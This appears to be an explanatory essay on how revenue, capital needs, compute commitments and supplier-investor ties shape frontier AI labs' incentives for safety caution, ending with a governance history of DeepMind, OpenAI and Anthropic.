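# Competition, capital and revenue among AI labs, and what they do to the case for caution

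## What AI labs sell, what they spend and what restraint means

Frontier labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers compete with them. Caution was part of the original purpose of both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and some of its researchers left in 2021 to found Anthropic, which put AI safety at the center of its mission. Frontier research needed more money than donors could supply, so both labs turned to investors and then to customers. They now run very large businesses, and people inside and outside the labs disagree about how this has affected their willingness to hold a model back. Revenue pays for safety researchers and helps a lab get through a delay, but it also means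 the lab loses more money for each month it waits.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed an S-1 on October 26, 2026 and has amended it several times since. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI will probably hold its own share sale in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and outsiders know much less about its finances.

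### How a frontier lab makes money

A lab first spends money on researchers and on compute, the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models. A model earns nothing during training. Once it is ready, the lab sells access to it for a monthly fee or by the amount of use. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market-research profile, puts the Claude Pro subscription at $20 a month and the larger Max plans at $100 or $200. Business customers mostly connect their own software to the model and pay for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than the average word. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic got 79% of its revenue from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions.

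At the prices Sacra lists, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes. If a programmer asks it to fix a fault in a large program, and it reads 2 million tokens of code and writes 100,000, the job costs $8 for reading and $2 for writing, or $10 in total. The same job costs $25 on Fable 5.1, which is priced at $10 and $50. Anthropic charges less for text that the model reads repeatedly, so a real bill could be lower. A person chatting with the model would need a long time to use that many tokens, but an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps without waiting for instructions, can use them in one task. Revenue can therefore grow quickly even when the number of customers does not, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives rising tokens per task as one reason for Anthropic's growth.

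A lab also uses compute for every sale, whereas an ordinary software company can sell one more copy of a program at almost no cost. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the previous quarter. Sacra points out that this ratio is not a profit margin on sales, because the spending also covers work other than answering customers, such as training new models. The same chips can answer customers, train models or run safety tests, so a lab that is short of chips has to choose among these uses.

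Labs also have to buy compute well before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This price difference pushes labs towards compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing power in future years. Anthropic's commitments now total about $895 billion, and its customers have promised far less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice.

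The lab then has to repeat the cycle, because models go out of date quickly. Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026) reports from the filing that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. That figure includes customers who moved from an old Claude model to a new one, and many of them might have stayed with the old one if nothing better had come out. It therefore doesn't show that a lab would lose most of its income within half a year if it skipped one release. The loss would depend on how readily customers would move to a competitor, and analysts differ on this. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them with each release. PitchBook, in *Anthropic* (2026), gives a lead on benchmarks a half-life of six to twelve months but expects switching costs to hold customers for longer.

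### Where the labs' money comes from

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a parent company, and they sell to different kinds of customers. In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described OpenAI as mostly a consumer business, with free access to ChatGPT and plans for advertising, and Anthropic as mainly serving other businesses. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which in the US means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

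A lab with no parent company can still depend on larger firms. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that all three have also invested in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its models.

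Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI belong to larger companies and can draw on income that has little to do with selling models. Google has its own chips and data centers and can put Gemini into Search, Android and its office software. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in early 2026, which gave it access to the rocket company's capital, and SpaceX went public in June. Axios remarked that investors in SpaceX would mainly be buying a space company with an AI business attached. In principle, a parent company with other income can fund a lab through a long delay, but it can also fund a race that the lab could never have financed alone. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals.

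The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, a venture-backed start-up; and Alibaba, a large e-commerce and cloud company. They are best known for open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Moonshot released the very large Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American hosting companies already offer it to their customers. A developer that releases its weights gives up some control and revenue, and closed labs such as Anthropic face a cheaper alternative. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back, and anyone with enough technical skill can remove its safeguards.

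What a lab loses by waiting depends about as much on its place in the race as on its source of money. An incumbent, a lab already at the frontier with customers and computing power, loses sales. A challenger, still trying to reach the frontier, has fewer sales to lose but may lose its chance of catching up.

### What caution can mean

Most discussion of commerce and AI safety has dealt only with the worry that labs cut corners because they are in a hurry to release models. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls this important but only one of several ways commerce affects safety. The word "caution" adds to the confusion because it can mean spending more on safety, delaying or limiting a release, or slowing research into more capable models, and money affects each of these differently.

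Safety spending is the easiest to reconcile with commercial success. A lab hires people to study how models go wrong, tests models for dangerous abilities, builds filters and pays outsiders to check the work. More revenue pays for more of this work, and the lab can usually keep selling as before. But it loses sales when it enforces its rules against customers who break them. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or its commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of those customers were doing anything dangerous, since some had only broken commercial terms. The more a lab earns from customers who break its rules, the more revenue it loses by enforcing them.

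Delaying or limiting a release costs more, because the lab has already paid to train the model. The best-known case is Anthropic's Mythos. In April 2026 the company announced that the model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws in software, and it withheld Mythos from the public. Partners still used the model to find and fix such flaws, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported. By the autumn Anthropic was offering a later model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for ordinary customers and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Limits like these let a lab keep part of the revenue, whereas a complete delay gives up all the sales the new model would have added. Those lost sales are likely to be greater for a larger business.

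A lab that holds a model back from customers can still use it internally. CNAS treats internal use as a separate market, alongside businesses, consumers and governments, and warns that it can hinder transparency and create risks that governments find hard to manage. A lab could keep its best model off the market for months while using it to build the next one, which would look like restraint to outsiders even though research was continuing at full speed.

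Pacing means slowing the rate at which model capabilities improve, without stopping development. A lab that does this loses almost nothing at first, because customers keep buying its existing models. The losses come later, when competitors have better models and the lab must still pay for the compute it committed to buy. Pacing is also the kind of caution that a lab has least reason to try alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside safety reviewers with access similar to an employee's) but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. He also reads the filing as building the business plan around AI that speeds up AI research. This is one commentator's reading of a legal document that Anthropic wrote for investors, and he thinks the company understates in it how much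 it would give up for safety. Still, his reading fits the incentives, because a lab that slows down or holds back whatever its rivals do (unilateral restraint) bears all the losses itself, while labs that do so together by agreement or by law (coordinated restraint) each keep roughly the place they had.

An outsider can't infer much from a growing safety budget about whether a lab would slow down. A lab can sincerely spend a great deal on safety and still refuse to slow its research, and its revenue may be part of the reason for both.

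### Who bears the harm

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A lab that hurries keeps the revenue, while any harm spreads across many people who had no part in the decision.

Suppose a lab has a new model ready to sell but has not finished testing how well it can hack. One more month of tests would cost the lab $1 billion in sales. It would also lower, by one percentage point, the chance that criminals use the model in an attack that costs $500 billion. On average, then, the tests prevent $5 billion of harm. Now suppose that the lab would bear a tenth of the damage itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, and that hospitals, banks and households would bear the rest. Waiting saves the lab $0.5 billion on average and costs it $1 billion. If it looks only at its own accounts it will release the model now, and other people will carry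 $4.5 billion of expected loss. The figures are invented, but the comparison holds for any figures. Let D be the sales the lab loses by waiting, H the size of the harm, p the amount by which waiting lowers the chance of it, and s the share of the harm that the lab would bear. Waiting pays for the lab only if

s × p × H > D.

Growing sales raise D. They may also raise s, because a rich company has more to lose in court and more customers to disappoint. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, p falls, because criminals could use that model instead. A careful lab would then lose its sales and prevent very little harm.

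The comparison is incomplete because D measures the lab's loss, not society's. Customers who cannot buy the new model either lose something too or buy from a competitor. Early release can also help outsiders, as it did when Anthropic's partners used Mythos to repair software. The externality is a reason to expect labs to wait too little, but it does not show that every delay would be worthwhile.

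The law can raise s, but only up to a point, because no company can pay out more than it has. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to Sacra, that liability for a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. CNAS recommends that Congress settle in advance who is liable when AI causes harm, and that the government encourage a market in AI insurance, so that the companies that create the risk bear more of the cost. Anthropic's legal form requires its directors to balance the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct against those of shareholders. They therefore have a duty to consider harm that the company would never pay for, but they decide how much weight to give it.

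Whether commercial success has on balance made the labs less careful is an empirical question. The answer depends partly on how the need for capital changed companies whose founders set out to be careful, and on who controls those companies now. It also depends on whether revenue makes a single lab more willing to wait, because it can afford to, or less willing, because it has more to lose. When several labs are earning this much, they may find it harder to agree on restraint, or they may have enough at stake to want it.

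## How much capital it takes to compete with the leading labs

### What a new lab has to pay for

A company that wants to reach the frontier must first pay for skilled researchers. Few have trained a model at the largest scale, and rich companies bid against each other for them. When Meta set out to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs and costs of AI development.

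The researchers then need chips for experiments. They test new methods and data on small models, drop many of these ideas, and retest the promising ones at a larger scale, because a method that helps a small model may not help a big one. The lab starts the final training run only after these experiments, and that run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to train one model.

Outsiders have measured the cost of the final training run better than any other cost. GPT-4's run cost about $40 million in 2023, counting electricity and wear on the chips. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive run up to July 2026 at roughly ten times that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used for training has grown about fivefold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys only about 49% more performance each year,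 so training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would have become about $2.6 billion by July 2026. Even the slower rate in Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) leads to about $1.3 billion. Either the cost of single runs has grown more slowly than the trend, or the data omit the largest recent runs. The second is quite possible, since Epoch AI has little information about closed models trained after early 2025.

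Whichever figure is right, the final training run is a small part of what a leading lab spends on research. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, and a $400 million run would be less than 4% of that. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, abandoned runs and other models. A newcomer would therefore need far more money than the final run costs, and would need much of it before that run began.

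Once the model is ready, the lab needs more chips to run it for customers. Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending using figures that The Information, a technology news site, reported near the end of that year. Out of about $9.7 billion, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures are approximate because they are projections from before the company published accounts.

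Labs rent most of their compute because building their own data centers requires a lot of capital and takes about two years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, and The Information cites an estimate of up to $50 billion from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. One gigawatt would supply about a million US homes. OpenAI had access to 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's price, building that much would have cost about $72 billion, more than five times OpenAI's revenue for the year. A newcomer that wants to rent has to find a provider that trusts it to pay.

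### What OpenAI has spent and Anthropic has promised

The most detailed accounts of OpenAI's finances are in Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron is a technology writer and a harsh critic of the AI companies, but the documents he saw had passed an audit, and the *Financial Times* verified them independently. They break down the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025, when its revenue was $13.07 billion.

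| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Total ($ billion) | Paid to Microsoft ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue, largely running models for customers | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 34.0 | 17.2 |

The operating loss was $20.92 billion, up from $8.78 billion the year before. The headline loss Zitron reports is larger, at $38.5 billion, mainly because accountants had to revalue investors' claims on the company when it converted to a for-profit. The revaluation used no cash.

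OpenAI ended the year with about $25 billion in cash, enough to cover roughly one more year of losses at the same rate, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round. Its sales have grown quickly since then. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its run-rate revenue, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, above $40 billion in August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so compute alone would take more than a year's revenue even at the August rate.

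Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But Mowshowitz calculates that when the company filed its S-1, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, because customers were covering most of its costs. Its largest financial burden is the future payments it has committed to make.

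Reports of those promises range from about $265.6 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they include different things. The lowest figure covers only fixed or minimum commitments as of June 30, 2026. It seems to exclude leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not yet started, which Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) puts at about $321.4 billion on the same date. Anthropic then signed more deals over the summer and autumn. Mowshowitz gives a total of roughly $800 billion from the October filing, and the separate items that Forlini took from the same filing add up to about that if none of them overlap.

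| Anthropic's compute commitments in the October S-1 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Deals with various providers starting in 2026 and 2027 | 417 |
| Further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | 125–150 |
| SpaceX, through 2029 | up to 120.5 |
| Rent for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic alone | 125.2 |
| Sum | 788–813 |

Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls after 2030. The company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from September 30, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, so it needs either more growth or its savings to meet those bills. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, roughly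 one it expects to beat nine times out of ten. He also said that if it bought too little compute, customers would go to competitors.

Some of the $900.9 billion is more binding than the rest. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The first SpaceX contract is much less binding. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the full monthly price, Anthropic would owe about $3.75 billion over the notice period, a twelfth of the nearly $45 billion total. Anthropic could also lose the chips on 90 days' notice if SpaceX chose to leave.

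### Suppliers that are also investors

The companies that sell compute to the labs also invest in them. Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Cape Fear Advisors also found a credit line in Amazon's accounts that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Amazon earns money from selling the compute and also gains when Anthropic's shares rise. In the first quarter of 2026, it booked a gain of $12.3 billion on its stakes in private companies, most of it from Anthropic. OpenAI has similar ties to Microsoft, and Amazon and Nvidia were among the lead investors in OpenAI's March funding round.

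Suppliers can also help without handing over cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got the use of about $35 billion worth of Google's AI chips. Investors lend money to a company that exists only for this deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, has guaranteed most of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders with that guarantee accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, $24 billion, while lenders without it wanted 8.5%. The difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth, because the lenders who have it are also repaid first.

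Google has made similar promises for five data centers that the company Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf. Altogether, Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. A lab can therefore build far more than it could finance alone if a bigger company backs it. A start-up without such a backer would have to pay more to borrow, or might not find lenders.

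In return, the suppliers get sales, a share of any rise in value and a close view of a competitor. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business in ways that help them compete with it. The suppliers get little formal control, because Anthropic has given its strategic business partners mainly Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. Their influence comes from deciding who gets scarce chips first and from having guaranteed debts that Anthropic can repay only if it keeps selling. No public evidence shows a supplier pressing a lab to release a model early, but a long pause that put repayment at risk would be costly for Broadcom and Google as well as for Anthropic.

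Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence. It built software that moves work among four kinds of chips from different makers, and it is now arranging its own data centers. The suppliers depend on Anthropic too, since a cloud company that expects $110 billion from one customer has good reason to keep that customer in business.

### How the challengers have done

Anthropic was once a challenger too, but entering the market cost far less then. It spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, about four days' spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Later challengers have had mixed results.

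xAI had the most money. It raised $20 billion in a single round in January 2026, shortly before it joined SpaceX, and SpaceX raised another $75 billion when it went public in June. Its Colossus 2 site in Memphis is the largest known AI data center, with the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. But when Epoch AI ranked the labs by the compute they had at the end of 2025, xAI probably came fifth. In 2026 it rented its older data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic in full. Anthropic may have paid well above the usual price, so the deal could simply have been good business. Still, a company that was short of chips for its own customers would hardly have given up a whole data center. SpaceX then reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*, credits to its AI business. Money got xAI into the small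 group of companies with computing power on this scale, and some of its return now comes from a rival's customers.

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure altogether. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, roughly what OpenAI spent on research and development every eight weeks that year. Safe Superintelligence had released no model by then, so outsiders could not judge how close it was to the frontier.

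Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, raised $2 billion that July. Three months later it released its first product, which helped customers adapt other companies' open-weight models. Two of its co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026, which shows how vulnerable a new lab is when its main asset is a small group of people. The French company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 from investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Mistral sells to European companies and governments, many of which want a supplier outside the United States, and it has built a business without the most capable models.

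DeepSeek came closest to the leading labs for the least money. In its early years it had no outside investors and relied on its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. The figure drew wide attention because people compared it with the full budgets of American labs, but it excluded DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Such work seems to account for most of a leading lab's research spending. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

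Five companies are a small sample, and Mistral and Thinking Machines may never have meant to match OpenAI in every area. But a few billion dollars has so far paid for a good research team or a business in a smaller market, and none of the three companies that raised about that much has taken the lead. The barrier may be getting higher. At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply, which left plenty for others to rent. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the total and keep growing a third faster than the rest of the world, they would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and growth that fast may well not last.

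### Why following costs less than leading

DeepSeek's results owed a lot to skill, but followers also have advantages that leaders can't. The leader pays for the experiments that fail. Once its model is on sale, competitors know that the goal is reachable and often have a fair idea of the method from published papers or researchers who change jobs. Chips also improve in the meantime. With 49% more performance per dollar each year, a training run that costs $400 million today would cost about $270 million next year and $180 million the year after, and better software would lower the cost further.

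Open-weight models save followers another large expense. A company that downloads one can skip most of the early training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from vast amounts of text, and pay only to improve the model for its own purposes.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that is behind writes many questions, collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than letting the weaker model learn by trial and error, because it sees a worked solution every time. DeepSeek compared the two methods in January 2025, starting from the same mid-sized model made by Alibaba. The model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition after long training by trial and error, compared with 72.6% after training on examples from R1, DeepSeek's stronger model.

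The answers cost very little. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's writing, they would cost about $640,000 in total at the current price of Opus 5.5. The follower still has to pay for its own chips and researchers, but it benefits from work that cost the leader billions.

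Followers do stay behind the leading labs. In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best open-weight model on that measure came from Z.ai, a Chinese company whose total expenses in the first half of 2025 were $312 million, about a fifteenth of Anthropic's average half-year spending in 2025. Z.ai's later models probably cost more, so the comparison shows only the rough size of the difference in spending.

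A lab can come close to the leaders in ability and still earn far less. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's count. Z.ai took in only $27 million in half a year. PitchBook argues that cheap open-weight models narrow the gap on benchmarks but don't match the leaders' connections to business customers' software. Large customers may therefore stay with a leading lab even when a free model could do much of the work.

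Distillation also makes followers depend on the leader, because they need a stronger model to copy. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it also prevented others from training on Mythos's answers. Withholding a model can therefore slow followers somewhat, though they can still develop the same abilities through their own research. If the lag in hacking ability stays at six to seven months, a lab that releases a model with dangerous hacking skills has about that long before people can download a similar model without the lab's safeguards.

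### What the fall in AI shares did to the supply of capital

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that a shortage of finance was unlikely to limit the leading labs in the near future. A few months later AI shares fell sharply, in a $2.5 trillion rout according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that important investors had balked at the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic wanted for its stock market listing.

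KSL's *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) described how a busy autumn calendar of technology listings had shrunk to Anthropic alone. OpenAI had postponed its own listing, according to Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The closing price of just over $97 implies an offer price of about $83, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had proposed less than a week earlier.

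Capital was still available in enormous amounts, but investors had become choosier about who got it. They had begun to distinguish between the labs even before the market fell. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because it was spending so much on compute, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. A falling market probably hurts start-ups most, since they have little revenue and will need funding for years before that changes.

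The suppliers may also be less able to help. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. The labs rent many of their chips from these companies, and Google has guaranteed some of the rent on Anthropic's data centers. If lenders become more cautious about the suppliers, a new lab will have trouble finding anyone to guarantee its debts.

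## How raising money changed who controls the labs

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought advanced AI could be dangerous and who wanted some protection from commercial pressure. All three then needed more money and gave up different things to get it. Some of their safeguards lasted much longer than others.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. DeepMind had little to sell and was competing for researchers with companies that could pay far more. In January 2014 Google bought the whole company for a reported £400 million and gave it computing power and a large research budget. The founders kept no controlling vote. They relied instead on Google's promises to set up an ethics and safety board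 and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

Google never publicly named the members of that board. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a stronger guarantee, and proposed legal structures in which Google would keep funding DeepMind while a more independent board controlled it. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that May. By then DeepMind had little to bargain with. It had lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent had written off £1.1 billion of its debts.

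In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. This gave him more influence over Google's AI, but no outside body can protect his decisions from Google's management. In 2025 Google dropped a company-wide pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### OpenAI's search for billions

OpenAI was partly a response to Google's lead. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That December they and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges and a promise of research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

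A nonprofit doesn't answer to shareholders, but it also can't raise money by selling shares. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind's total costs that year were about $442 million.

Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that its founders discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017 and fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. Ilya Sutskever warned him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In early 2018 Musk backed a plan to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and he left the board after the others declined. That December he wrote to them about money again: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

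OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection probably favors OpenAI. But the two sides agreed on the cost.

To raise money, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control in March 2019. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

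Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion in total by early 2023. In return it got a share of future profits, a licence to use OpenAI's models and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. It got no seat on the board. The licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's directors would decide when OpenAI had built it, so on paper OpenAI had kept its main safeguard.

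### The board crisis and the end of the profit cap

In November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had expected to sell shares soon in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

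A law firm that later investigated the dismissal for OpenAI found that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The episode therefore gives little evidence of whether the board would have stopped a dangerous model. But it does show how weak a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive can be when the company's main supplier is ready to hire the whole staff.

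Investors then began to ask OpenAI to change its structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, and disclosed that the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit give up control, but it first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

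OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 was a compromise. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Microsoft held about 27% and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26%. Microsoft's stake was worth roughly $135 billion, about ten times what it had committed, so the old cap on returns may not yet have reduced its gains. The cap would have mattered most if AI produced enormous profits, the case OpenAI had designed it for. The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the cap in exchange for its shares and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold.

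The Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general obtained a condition that those directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' returns on safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. But when the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people meant to oversee the company were also running it.

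### Anthropic's early investors

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six former colleagues. He has denied the common claim that they left because of the Microsoft deal, and says it made more sense to follow their own vision than to argue with someone else's.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 (Dubach, *Two Anthropics*, 2026). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also invested in DeepMind and paid for research on the risks of AI, led the round. Anthropic's first investors included people who shared its founders' worries about those risks. The amount they invested would now buy little more than a day of the company's compute. The next round raised $580 million in 2022, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so whoever bought them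 from the bankrupt exchange would gain no say over Anthropic.

By 2023 the founders wanted much more money. Anthropic planned to raise up to $5 billion, according to a presentation to investors that the news site TechCrunch obtained. In it, Anthropic argued that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Amazon and Google supplied much of the money. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023, the first half of the $8 billion it eventually lent, and Google agreed a month later to invest up to $2 billion. Both companies got a stake in Anthropic and a large cloud customer, but neither got a seat on the board. Unlike DeepMind, which had sold itself to one buyer, Anthropic took money from two competing companies, which made it harder for either to dictate terms.

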